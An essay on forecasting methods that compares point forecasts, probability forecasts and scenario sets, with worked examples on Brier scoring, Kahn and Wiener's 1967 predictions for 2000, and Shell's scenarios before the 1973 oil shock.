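# Scenarios and Point Forecasts in Predicting Technology and AI Progress

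## What forecasts and scenarios are, and how each can be judged

Technology forecasting means estimating when a new technology will arrive, how fast it will improve and how widely people will use it. Governments and companies want these estimates because many of their decisions, such as whether to build a power station or fund a research programme, succeed or fail decades later. Scenario planning, which developed alongside forecasting, means writing several accounts of the future and asking how a decision would fare in each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

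Whether scenarios or forecasts work better is an old question that AI has made more pressing. In *Claim*, a 2014 post written as part of forecasting work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), Vipul Naik argued that scenarios are the more promising tool for understanding AI progress. Naik wrote that just asking experts for dates can give "a fake sense of precision", but conceded that forecasts are easier to score. This makes the two approaches hard to compare, because scenarios mostly don't produce results that anyone can check.

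### One arrival date, three kinds of answer

A point forecast gives a single number or date, with no statement of uncertainty. If a haulage company asked when driverless lorries would carry ordinary freight on public motorways, a point forecast might be "2035". A probability forecast gives the chance of an event or spreads the chances over many dates. For the same question, it might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2050, leaving 20% for after 2050 or never. These figures are invented.

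The company could instead ask for a scenario set. A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold and why, and it need not be the most likely course. A scenario set contains several, built to differ on the uncertainties that matter most to the decision. In one, regulators might open a few motorway corridors early, and the lorries stay on them. In another, each country writes its own rules, and cross-border freight still uses drivers. In a third, a run of accidents halts new licences for a decade.

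A point forecast is easy to understand, and once the lorries arrive anyone can count the years by which it missed. But it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. In 1906 a weather forecaster named Cooke remarked that confidence forms "a very important part of the prediction", and lecturers at CUSO, a network of Swiss universities, still quote him. It is also unclear whether "2035" is meant as the median, the most likely year or the average. In the spread of chances above, the median is 2036. The most likely year could well be earlier, because the late dates trail off over decades, and there is no average, because some of the probability is on "never".

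Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. A single date given without a probability therefore can't be checked for calibration. With fifty such dates from one forecaster, we can measure the average error and check whether the dates are consistently too early, but we still can't compare the forecaster's confidence with the results. Treating every date as a claim of 100% certainty would be unfair to someone who meant it as a best guess.

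The debate between "forecasts" and "scenarios" involves three methods, because a forecast can be either a single point or a probability distribution, and people often confuse these two. In *Scenarios*, the best-known defence of the scenario method, Wack (1985) argues that no single "right" projection can be deduced from past behaviour. This is a good objection to a point forecast such as "2035", but a much weaker one against a forecast that gives 2035 and the years around it a modest share of the probability.

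A probability forecast can also set bounds instead of giving a full curve. Naik quotes Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2013 that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was fewer than 30 years away, and just as unreasonable to be 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Muehlhauser thought this constrained the distribution "quite a lot". The bounds are looser than they sound, because they still allow someone to put 69% on either the next 30 years or a date more than a century away.

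### How planners build a scenario set

Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, began with predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who has a report of the rain can know that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares. Shell's planners looked for predetermined elements in the oil market before 1973. For the haulage company, driver retirements up to 2036 are a predetermined element, because the drivers who will retire are already driving and the company has their ages on file.

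Wack adds that there are seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single-line forecast. The rest is uncertain, but not every uncertainty deserves a scenario. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework*, which follows a British government guide, describes the usual way to sort them. Planners plot each force for change by its impact and its unpredictability, and keep the ones that rank high on both. These are the critical uncertainties, and each scenario assumes different outcomes for them. The price of diesel is hard to predict, but it affects lorries with and without drivers about equally, so planners would probably drop it, while they would keep cross-border licensing.

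A weak scenario exercise stops at a high case and a low case. Wack had little patience for scenarios that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. One problem with them is that a single variable never moves alone in the real world, according to a summary of research on Wack's papers by Futurescreening (2015). If driverless lorries spread, wages, insurance premiums and freight rates change too. A scenario is internally consistent if everything in it could be true together. If lorries drive themselves everywhere in a scenario but hauliers still compete desperately for drivers, it needs an explanation or a rewrite.

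Planners also name signposts, observable events that would show which scenario is coming about. An insurer charging less for an empty cab than for one with a driver would be a signpost towards the corridor scenario. In a companion post, *Scenario planning* (2014), Naik treats signposts as one of the main ways a set of scenarios could be useful, because people who recognise which scenario is unfolding can act sooner. Signposts also make it possible for observations to contradict a scenario.

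The same post reports a guideline that the scenarios, usually two or three, should be about equally probable, with chances such as 25%, 35% and 40% rather than 1%, 10% and 89%. Naik is unsure how firm this rule is. But a planner who follows it has to make rough probability judgements, even if they say they are not forecasting.

### Exploring, predicting and wishing

People also use the word "scenario" for other things. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

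The sets of scenarios described so far are exploratory, meaning they describe what can happen. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports a current example, the British government's five scenarios for AI in 2030, which range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to rapidly accelerating progress.

Other authors describe in detail the one path they think most likely. Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way, but they note that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would not have done so. A detailed path is much like a set of point forecasts joined by a story, and readers can check it date by date. Adding detail, however, makes the whole path less likely. If a path has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the steps before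 it, the whole path has a chance of about 35%. Even if it were more likely than any other path of equal detail, it would probably not happen.

Some scenarios describe the future their authors want. The Lincoln Institute's *What Is Scenario Planning?* notes that some planning exercises aim at a desired end state while others explore different futures. The British guide, GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), calls the first kind "visioning" and pairs it with "backcasting", which means working out the steps that would lead to the preferred future. Readers should not fault a vision for failing to come true. But if an author doesn't say which kind of scenario they are presenting, a failed prediction can pass as exploration.

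### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the most common way to mark a probability forecast. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used it on 199 questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each possible outcome, take the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if not), square it, and add up the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 90%, and so gives 10% to its not happening. If it happens, the score is

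$$(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.02.$$

If it does not, the score is

$$(0.9-0)^2 + (0.1-1)^2 = 1.62.$$

Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a permanent 50% earns 0.5. The final score is an average over questions. (Some forecasting sites square only one of the two gaps, which halves every score.)

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower is better. Suppose someone believes the chance of an event is 70% but says 90% to sound decisive. Given that belief, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62, or 0.50. Saying 70% would give an expected score of 0.42, the lowest of any forecast they could make.

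A single question shows very little about who forecasts well, though. In the same tournament, the best forecasters put the chance of a lethal clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011 at roughly 20%, the historical rate, and lowered it as weeks passed without one. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained individuals, averaging 1.44 against 1.31, although they were clearly better over the whole tournament. The problem is severe for arrival dates, because each technology arrives only once. The haulage company can score its distribution when the lorries come, but it needs many other forecasts by the same person to learn whether the forecaster is calibrated.

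Good forecasting also requires discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Mellers and colleagues call this "resolution". Suppose 30 of 100 technologies arrive by a deadline. Ann gives each technology a 30% chance, while Ben gives 60% to the 30 that arrive and 40% to the 70 that do not. Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts do not distinguish the technologies that arrive from the rest. Ben's forecasts separate the two groups perfectly but are badly calibrated, because every technology he gave 60% arrives and none he gave 40% does.

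The formula in Mellers and colleagues' paper splits the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{variability}.$$

Variability depends only on how common the events are, so it is the same for both forecasters. On the halved scale, which the formula uses, the numbers come out like this:

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | Score |
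|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Ben does better than Ann. Someone who knew Ben's habits could correct Ben's forecasts by moving them closer to 0% or 100%, but no adjustment to Ann's would produce a ranking of technologies. Calling a forecaster "well calibrated" is therefore weaker praise than it sounds. The tournament's "superforecasters", the top 2% of the first year, were better calibrated than everyone else, but Mellers and colleagues attributed much of the superforecasters' accuracy to resolution.

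### Causal density

Some subjects may be too hard to forecast, however skilled the forecaster. Jim Manzi, an American software entrepreneur, offered a reason in his 2010 City Journal essay *What Social Science Does and Doesn't Know* and again in his book *Uncontrolled* (2012). He attributes the difficulty to causal density, the number of causes that affect an outcome and interact with each other. Kevin Drum's review of the book, reproduced in the blog post *Causal density* (2013), gives a planet's orbit as an example of low causal density, since gravity is almost the only cause that matters. Medicine is in the middle of the range, and human affairs are at the high end.

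One of Manzi's best examples is an experiment on domestic violence. In 1981 and 1982 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman had Minneapolis police respond to minor incidents in one of three ways, chosen at random: arrest the assailant, advise both parties, or send the assailant away for eight hours. Arrest led to fewer repeat calls, and many cities made it mandatory. Researchers then repeated the experiment in six other places. Arrest reduced reoffending in three of them and increased it in the other three. Sherman later suggested that arrest shames people in stable communities with high employment and angers people elsewhere. That is plausible, but Manzi points out that it is a guess that would need further experiments to test.

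Causal density applies to forecasting only with some care, because Manzi was asking whether anyone can learn what a policy does, not when something will happen. Any one person's death has many interacting causes, yet life insurers predict the yearly number of deaths quite well because chance differences between individuals average out. The arrival of a technology is a single event, so there is nothing to average over. This is partly why some writers hold that causal density makes it impossible to forecast a date for advanced AI.

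### Two meanings of "outperform"

The claim that scenarios outperform forecasts could mean that scenarios come closer to what happened or that they lead to better decisions. The meteorology paper *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, how well it matches the observed weather, from its value, how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. The relationship between the two is nonlinear, and Murphy warned that a forecast that scores higher on a given measure of quality may not be more valuable.

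A less accurate forecast can lead to a better decision. Suppose the haulage company can convert a depot now for £1 million, but will lose £5 million if driverless lorries arrive by 2030 and the depot is not ready. The rule in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, is to act whenever the probability is greater than the cost divided by the loss, which here is 20%. Suppose also that events like this one happen a quarter of the time, and that one forecaster says 15% and another says 60%. The first is much more accurate, with an expected Brier score of about 0.40 against 0.62. But 15% is below the 20% threshold, so if the company follows the first forecaster, it leaves the depot alone and loses £1.25 million on average. If it follows the second, it converts the depot for £1 million.

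The company cannot apply this rule using the forecast "2035" or a set of scenarios without probabilities, because neither gives a probability for 2030. People who use such scenarios look instead for a robust plan, one that does acceptably in all of them, though it may be the best in none. A short lease on a convertible depot might qualify. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East compares this approach to the rules for long flights, under which twin-engine aircraft fly longer routes so that they can land safely if one engine fails.

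Each meaning of "outperform" needs its own evidence. To compare accuracy, researchers need forecasts recorded beforehand, on questions whose answers independent judges would agree on. They must test both methods on the same questions, and on enough of them that luck is unlikely to decide the result. They should also compare both methods with a simple baseline, such as the historical rate.

Judging a method by its effect on decisions requires evidence of what the organisation would have done without it. Manzi gives an example of why this is so hard to establish. An economist predicts that unemployment in two years will be 8% with a stimulus bill and 10% without it. If the bill passes and unemployment is 10%, the economist can say that it would have been 12% without the bill, and nobody can rerun the two years to check. Advocates of scenarios face much the same problem. GO-Science admits that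 proving after the event that a benefit came from futures work "will be hard". Naik adds that the companies that took up scenario planning early may have been the ones that already planned well. Randomly assigning people or organisations to methods would deal with this selection problem, but most of the evidence consists of case histories.

One of these, which Chermack and colleagues summarise, comes from a NASA insider. After 2005, a team at the Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios that took commercial and international spaceflight seriously. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Private spacecraft now carry NASA's astronauts, so the team was right to take commercial spaceflight seriously, but its scenarios changed nothing at first. According to the study, the exercise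 contributed to later partnerships and a shift in thinking. It may have, but the rise of the companies would have pushed NASA the same way. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on how the scenarios had informed their strategy.

### Why a scenario set resists scoring

Many advocates of scenarios reject accuracy as a test. According to a 2013 retrospective in Harvard Business Review, Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future". That is a fair description of the aim, but it means scenarios can be justified only by showing that they lead to better decisions, and evidence for that is the hardest to get.

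Scenarios without probabilities also cannot be given a Brier score, because there is no gap between probability and outcome to square. If events turn out close to one of the haulage company's three scenarios, its planners can point to that one, and writing six would have doubled their chances of a resemblance without any penalty. Real events also tend to mix elements from several scenarios, so two honest judges may disagree about which one came true. Adding probabilities does not help much. If the three scenarios cover every possibility and are rated equally likely, the Brier score is (1/3 − 1)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.67, whichever of them happens and however good the scenarios are.

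Parts of a scenario set can still be checked. A predetermined element holds in every scenario, so it is in effect a confident forecast and can be wrong. A signpost implies a conditional forecast, for example that if insurers cut their rates for empty cabs, the rest of the corridor scenario should follow. An outcome far outside all the scenarios also counts against the set, if it came with a statement of what it was meant to cover.

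*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposed combining plausible futures with judgements of how likely they are. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a joint paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives a procedure for doing this. Planners identify the forces behind each scenario and the signals that would reveal those forces, then turn the signals into questions with definite answers for forecasters. They incorporate the forecasters' probabilities into the scenarios, and revisit their assumptions when a question resolves in a surprising way. The resulting Brier scores measure the forecasters' accuracy. Measuring how much the scenarios contributed would require a comparison with questions written without them.

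## Kahn and Wiener's 1967 predictions for the year 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* contains both a long list of predictions and a set of scenarios for a date that has now passed. Few other books let readers compare the two methods as used by the same authors. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, in 1961. Shell later adapted his scenario method for business. The book grew out of a request from the Commission on the Year 2000, a group convened by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, for a list of likely and possible developments that its members could use as a starting point. Kahn and Wiener summarised their work in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*.

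### A hundred innovations and nine worlds

The list contains one hundred technical innovations for the last third of the century. Some, such as home computers and "two-way pocket phones", are now ordinary, while others, such as programmed dreams and individual flying platforms, are not. Kahn and Wiener thought most readers would call the first 25 items progress and that many would object to the next 25, because of risks such as nuclear proliferation or loss of privacy. They included the last fifty partly to show how easy it was to produce a list of a hundred. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that without the reasoning behind the selection the predictions had only "amusement value", but exempted the projections of population and national income. The book also lists 25 "less likely but important possibilities" and ten radical ones that Kahn and Wiener did not expect by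 2000, "or perhaps ever".

The scenarios start from a "surprise-free projection". Kahn and Wiener extended thirteen long-running trends, including urbanisation, literacy and population growth, and adjusted them where theory or evidence gave a reason to. Continuing the population trend without adjustment would have given 7.2 billion people in 2000, but their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. The projection leaves out upheavals such as wars, revolutions and depressions, though Kahn and Wiener noted that such events had dominated the century until then.

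Kahn and Wiener developed the surprise-free projection into a more detailed "Standard World", then described eight "canonical variations" on it. Two are more integrated worlds, with arms control and cooperation among the powers. Three are almost as peaceful but more inward-looking, and three are in greater disarray, though without a large central war. Within the last two groups, the worlds differ in whether Communism decays or gains strength, or whether Europe or Japan surges ahead.

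Kahn and Wiener did not claim that the Standard World would come about. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, quotes their explanation. Among a thousand things that could happen, the surprise-free projection might have a chance of much less than one in a hundred and still be likelier than any of the other 999. They wrote that it "could be 'most probable' and still be quite improbable". If its chance were half of one percent, for example, it would be about five times as likely as the average alternative, but the odds against it would still be 199 to 1. The fact that the Standard World didn't happen therefore doesn't refute it.

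### Scoring the list

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the hundred innovations independently. They used a five-point scale: 1 for "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true; 2 for "Okay", a good one that came true; 3 for "Not Yet"; 4 for "Oops"; and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the innovations had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

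The best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and excavation, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

The pass mark is strict enough that an item fails, with an average of 2.125, if seven judges say "Okay" and the eighth says "Not Yet". The judges also differed greatly on how many items had come true. They disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which was very likely to come true over any third of a century.

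Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later graded the same list alone and found that 49% of the predictions had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. Hines had looked for such track records after scoring forecasts by Hines and colleagues at about 67%, and was disappointed by the lower figure here. The 67% came from futurists grading their own work, which may explain some of the gap. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took a different sample of forecasts from the book, including numerical projections. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned the study. Of the 32 forecasts that Mullins's team could verify, 12 (37.5%) succeeded.

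### Ninety to ninety-five per cent of what?

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a success rate much higher than 45%. That rate would be fine if they had given each item an even chance, but they wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it had "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, usually long before. They added in brackets, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

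Muehlhauser considers two readings of this sentence. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive. In that case they were hugely overconfident and did worse than untrained people answering general knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Or they may have agreed that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood", which might mean a probability anywhere from 65% to 90%. They would still be overconfident, but less so.

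Muehlhauser finds it somewhat hard to imagine that anyone expected nearly all of such a radical list to come true, but he still prefers the first reading because of the 25 "less likely" possibilities that follow the list. Kahn and Wiener described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which implies odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If every item on the shorter list was less likely than every item on the longer one, each of the hundred must have had a chance above 83%.

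This argument is good but not conclusive. One list can be less likely overall than another even if the two overlap, and Kahn and Wiener did not rule out an overlap. Their wording also varies, and they gave no percentage that would settle what they meant. In *Toward the Year 2000* they wrote that innovation would "almost certainly" occur in all hundred areas, which supports Muehlhauser, but the heading above the list calls the innovations only "likely". The book calls the innovations "probable" in one place and "very likely" in another.

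Even on the mildest reading, which gives each of the 90 items a 65% chance, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 58 successes, but Albright's panel found about 45. If they meant 90% for every item, their Brier score on the panel's verdicts would be about 0.90, worse than the 0.50 they would get by always answering 50%. Counting Hines's near misses as successes would raise the success rate to 74%, which is enough for the mildest reading but well short of 90%. Kahn and Wiener were probably overconfident, but whether they were extremely overconfident depends on how one reads a sentence in brackets and how strictly one grades the predictions.

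Albright's panel judged only the main list. Scoring the 25 less likely items as well would test whether Kahn and Wiener could distinguish more likely developments from less likely ones, which a single hit rate can't show. If only a tenth of the less likely items had arrived by 2000, for example, Kahn and Wiener could at least make that distinction.

### Did steady trends make computing predictable?

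Albright sorted the hundred items into nine fields, including defence, aerospace, materials and health. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. If computers and communication made up about a fifth of the list, which looks roughly right, only around 36% of the other items were accurate.

Albright attributes the difference to steady trends. By 1967, the technologies behind computing and communication had been growing more capable and cheaper for some time. Falling costs make innovation cheaper, which lets more people learn and contribute and keeps the trend going. Albright advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similar trends.

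Computing was hard to single out in 1967 by its steady trend, because other fields had trends too. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in new materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than actually happened. Airliners, for example, had been getting faster for decades, and the list includes "giant supersonic jets", but most passengers in 2000 flew no faster than passengers in 1967. Computing differed in that its trend continued, which was much harder to see in advance. Albright's feedback between cost and innovation may explain why it continued, but one successful field out of nine is weak evidence for a general rule.

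Kay adds that electronics was the one area where extending the trend would have underestimated the pace of change. The trend could still produce accurate forecasts because each item on the list only had to arrive by 2000. A forecaster who expected pocket phones in 1999 would score the same as one who expected them in 1985, and when a field moves faster than expected, almost everything on such a list comes true. The 80% score therefore shows that Kahn and Wiener knew what direction computing would take, but not that they could have predicted when each advance would arrive.

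Mullins found some support for trends in a larger sample of 435 verified forecasts from 16 documents. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for those based on expert opinion. But the success rate of trend forecasts ranged from 68% in a NASA report on space to 20% in a United Nations report on agriculture, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. The two methods were not used on the same questions, so differences in subject may explain some of the gap.

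### Whether the scenarios did better

Nobody appears to have scored the Standard World and its eight variations systematically. Mullins files *The Year 2000* under "gaming and scenarios", a category with a success rate of 30%, but that figure is for individual predictions extracted from such documents, not for sets of scenarios. Muehlhauser left the scenarios out of the evaluation, but suggested that it would be a small, surprising point in favour of the method if one of the nine worlds had more or less captured the real world of 2000. Muehlhauser also suggested that if the real world was radically different from all nine, readers might doubt that the method is useful, though they couldn't fairly call the scenarios a bad forecast.

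The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free figure of 6.4 billion was about 5% too high, while the simple continuation of the trend was 18% too high. For the American economy, they gave a range from under $1.5 trillion to nearly $4 trillion in 1965 dollars, with a best estimate close to the top. Real output slightly more than tripled, from $692 billion in 1965 to about $2.3 trillion. This was well within the range, but the range was wide, and the best estimate was far too high.

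These results fit Kahn and Wiener's own view that broad trends are much easier to project than sequences of unique events. But even population forecasts can be wrong. At one of the Commission's meetings, Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. It already had 190 million in 1965. The forecast's organiser had warned that it would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but Revelle said everybody accepted the number and ignored the condition.

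The nine worlds also share assumptions that can be checked, including that the older nations would see few frontier changes, and only minor ones. The table of countries for 2000 includes East Germany, Czechoslovakia and a Soviet Union of 350 million people, none of which still existed by then. Kahn and Wiener listed 10% annual growth in China among the surprises their projection excluded, but China grew at close to that rate for the last two decades of the century. The book also contains more extreme stories, including several nuclear wars and a major depression, but these didn't happen either.

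Kahn and Wiener warned that any period of decades would probably bring at least one turning point that diverted current trends. Kahn compared the work to a horse race in which the aim was not to pick the winner, "only to describe most of the important horses". That aim is reasonable, and readers can test whether the scenarios met it. Two of the eight variations feature a decaying Communist movement, but the break-up of the Soviet Union was a major omission.

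We can't check which of the nine worlds came closest. The year 2000 had arms control treaties and a European Union, as in the integrated worlds. It also had a much weakened Communist movement, as in one inward-looking world and one disorderly one, and the Balkans had just been through a decade of war. Kahn and Wiener expected reality to alternate between themes in this way, and they attached no probabilities to the variations. Only the list had anything like a score, so the case neither supports nor refutes the claim that scenarios come closer to what happens than forecasts do.

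### What hit rates can teach

Success rates below half are common in retrospective studies. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did little or no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which is a problem for scenarios because they mostly describe effects.

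In Mullins's whole sample, 35% of the forecasts succeeded. Mullins also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten, but the longer forecasts were allowed larger errors. A forecast generally counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. In an earlier study of technology forecasts, published in 2013, Fye and colleagues from the same group found that accuracy fell beyond ten years.

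Mullins reports that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but timing error can be measured only for events that eventually happened. The forecast of human hibernation, which never happened, would not count as too early.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed Mullins's results along with earlier evaluations, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti (2018), and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. For a 1967 projection of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, the figures in the two available sources differed substantially, and one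 source counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. *The Year 2000* is better than most because it includes a remark in brackets that gives some basis for debating its calibration.

The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious problem. Anyone can get a high hit rate by predicting easy things, and nobody in 1967 polled engineers on the same hundred items. Lasers and business computers already existed, so an ordinary engineer might have rated both as very promising. Kahn and Wiener's 45% would look impressive if engineers had averaged 30% correct, but their effort would have added nothing if engineers had averaged 60%. Mullins calculated that a randomly guessed date would succeed 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing. It is a low one, since no informed person guesses dates at random.

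Muehlhauser adds that few of these forecasters had much reason to strive for accuracy, because often nobody had a concrete plan to check the results. Arb Research, a consultancy, has since scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who also aimed to entertain their readers. Philip Tetlock's records of experts' political forecasts have fewer of these faults, but when he published the main results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Open Philanthropy responded by continuing to make long-range forecasts with probabilities attached and waiting for them to come due, which takes at least ten years.

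## Shell's scenarios and the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on Western countries that supported Israel. The price of crude oil rose from around $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks, according to Shell's history of its scenario work (Shell, 2013). Shell's planners had presented scenarios of an oil crisis to top management a year earlier, and advocates of scenarios cite this case more than any other. It inspired Singapore's government to adopt the method in 1991. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) mentions a US government report that estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

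### Planning for more of the same

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised system called the Unified Planning Machinery. It planned the whole business, from the oil well to the petrol station, for six years ahead, with only the first year in detail. Wack writes that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". That was a good assumption for a while, because before 1973 the oil industry had grown more steadily than any other major industry. Steady growth also made mistakes cheap. If Shell built a refinery too early, a year or two of normal growth in demand would use its capacity.

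But looking only six years ahead was not enough for a company whose projects took so long to build. Shell studied the year 2000 and then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. Both exercises concluded that the long surplus of oil would end and that sellers would gain power over buyers.

Shell's planners also tried probabilities. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, describes a "probabilistic" study from January 1971 in which they apparently couldn't conceive of oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist three years later. The study gave a range instead of a single number, but the range was far too narrow to help.

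### Why Wack thought the price had to rise

Wack's argument started with demand. For many years the importing countries' demand for oil had grown by about a million barrels a day each year, and later by about two million. Projections for the mid-1970s were much higher. After American oil production peaked, the United States had met its growing energy needs with natural gas, but gas production levelled off in 1972 because its price was regulated. Coal producers weren't expanding because of forecasts that nuclear power would take over, and too few nuclear plants were working. Even a 3% or 4% rise in American energy demand therefore meant a large rise in oil imports. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year, and its demand for oil by about 20%.

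Most of the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East, so Wack's team worked out what governments there would gain by pumping it. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, which would make higher prices more attractive to Iran than higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but at the output the companies wanted, it would earn more than it could usefully spend. The surplus would lose value to inflation in banks, while oil left in the ground would keep its value. Sheikh Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, said much the same in 1972.

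The team then sorted the exporting countries by their reserves and their ability to spend oil income productively. Wack reports that no country had plenty of both. Indonesia, for example, had a large population and a great need for money, but far smaller reserves than Saudi Arabia.

By 1976, then, most producers would be pumping as much as they technically could, and the others would have little reason to pump more. Without spare capacity, buyers could not turn to other suppliers if producers raised the price. In 1975 the producers were due to renegotiate the Tehran agreement, which set their governments' income per barrel, and this gave them an obvious occasion to raise prices. Wack came to see a large price rise as a predetermined element, because its causes were already in place. The 15-year studies had found that only something close to a lasting worldwide depression could prevent it.

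This argument depended on fewer causes than most forecasts of human affairs. A small number of governments controlled the oil, their interests were fairly clear, and nearly all the pressures pushed the price up. That made a price rise predictable, but Wack says the team didn't know how soon it would come or how large it would be. They knew that a market without spare capacity couldn't absorb a war in the region, but they didn't predict the 1973 war.

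### From "So what!" to three miracles

The team's first scenarios, in 1971, made little use of this reasoning. The first of the four continued the existing forecasts. In the second, producing governments tripled their take and economic growth slowed. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took demand away from oil. The set was consistent and covered a wide range, but managers couldn't base any decision on it.

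Wack explains this by comparing the scenarios with drilling. Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what they would find. They could base those decisions on geological theory and results from similar fields, but the scenarios listed uncertainties without giving managers a way to judge them.

In September 1972 Wack presented six new scenarios in two groups. In the A group an oil shortage arrived in 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private companies dealt with it, governments intervened, or nobody solved it. In the B group there was enough oil. Shell's existing plans to build refineries and order tankers depended on the B group, so the team worked out what would have to be true for each B scenario to happen.

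One scenario required ten years of low economic growth, although a boom was already beginning. Another, which Wack calls "totally artificial", had producers and consumers cooperating with great foresight. The third required three "miracles". First, explorers had to find enough oil everywhere at once to supply, for example, 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia and 13 million from Africa by 1985. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of having the necessary reserves. With just three provinces and independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would have been under 3%. Second, all the major producers had to run down their reserves to suit their customers. Third, with no spare capacity, there could be no wars in the region, no natural disasters and no unexpected peaks in demand.

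This way of testing a forecast could be useful well beyond the oil industry. Managers who expect steady growth may never have listed the conditions that growth requires, and an assumption that seems cautious may depend on several unlikely events all happening.

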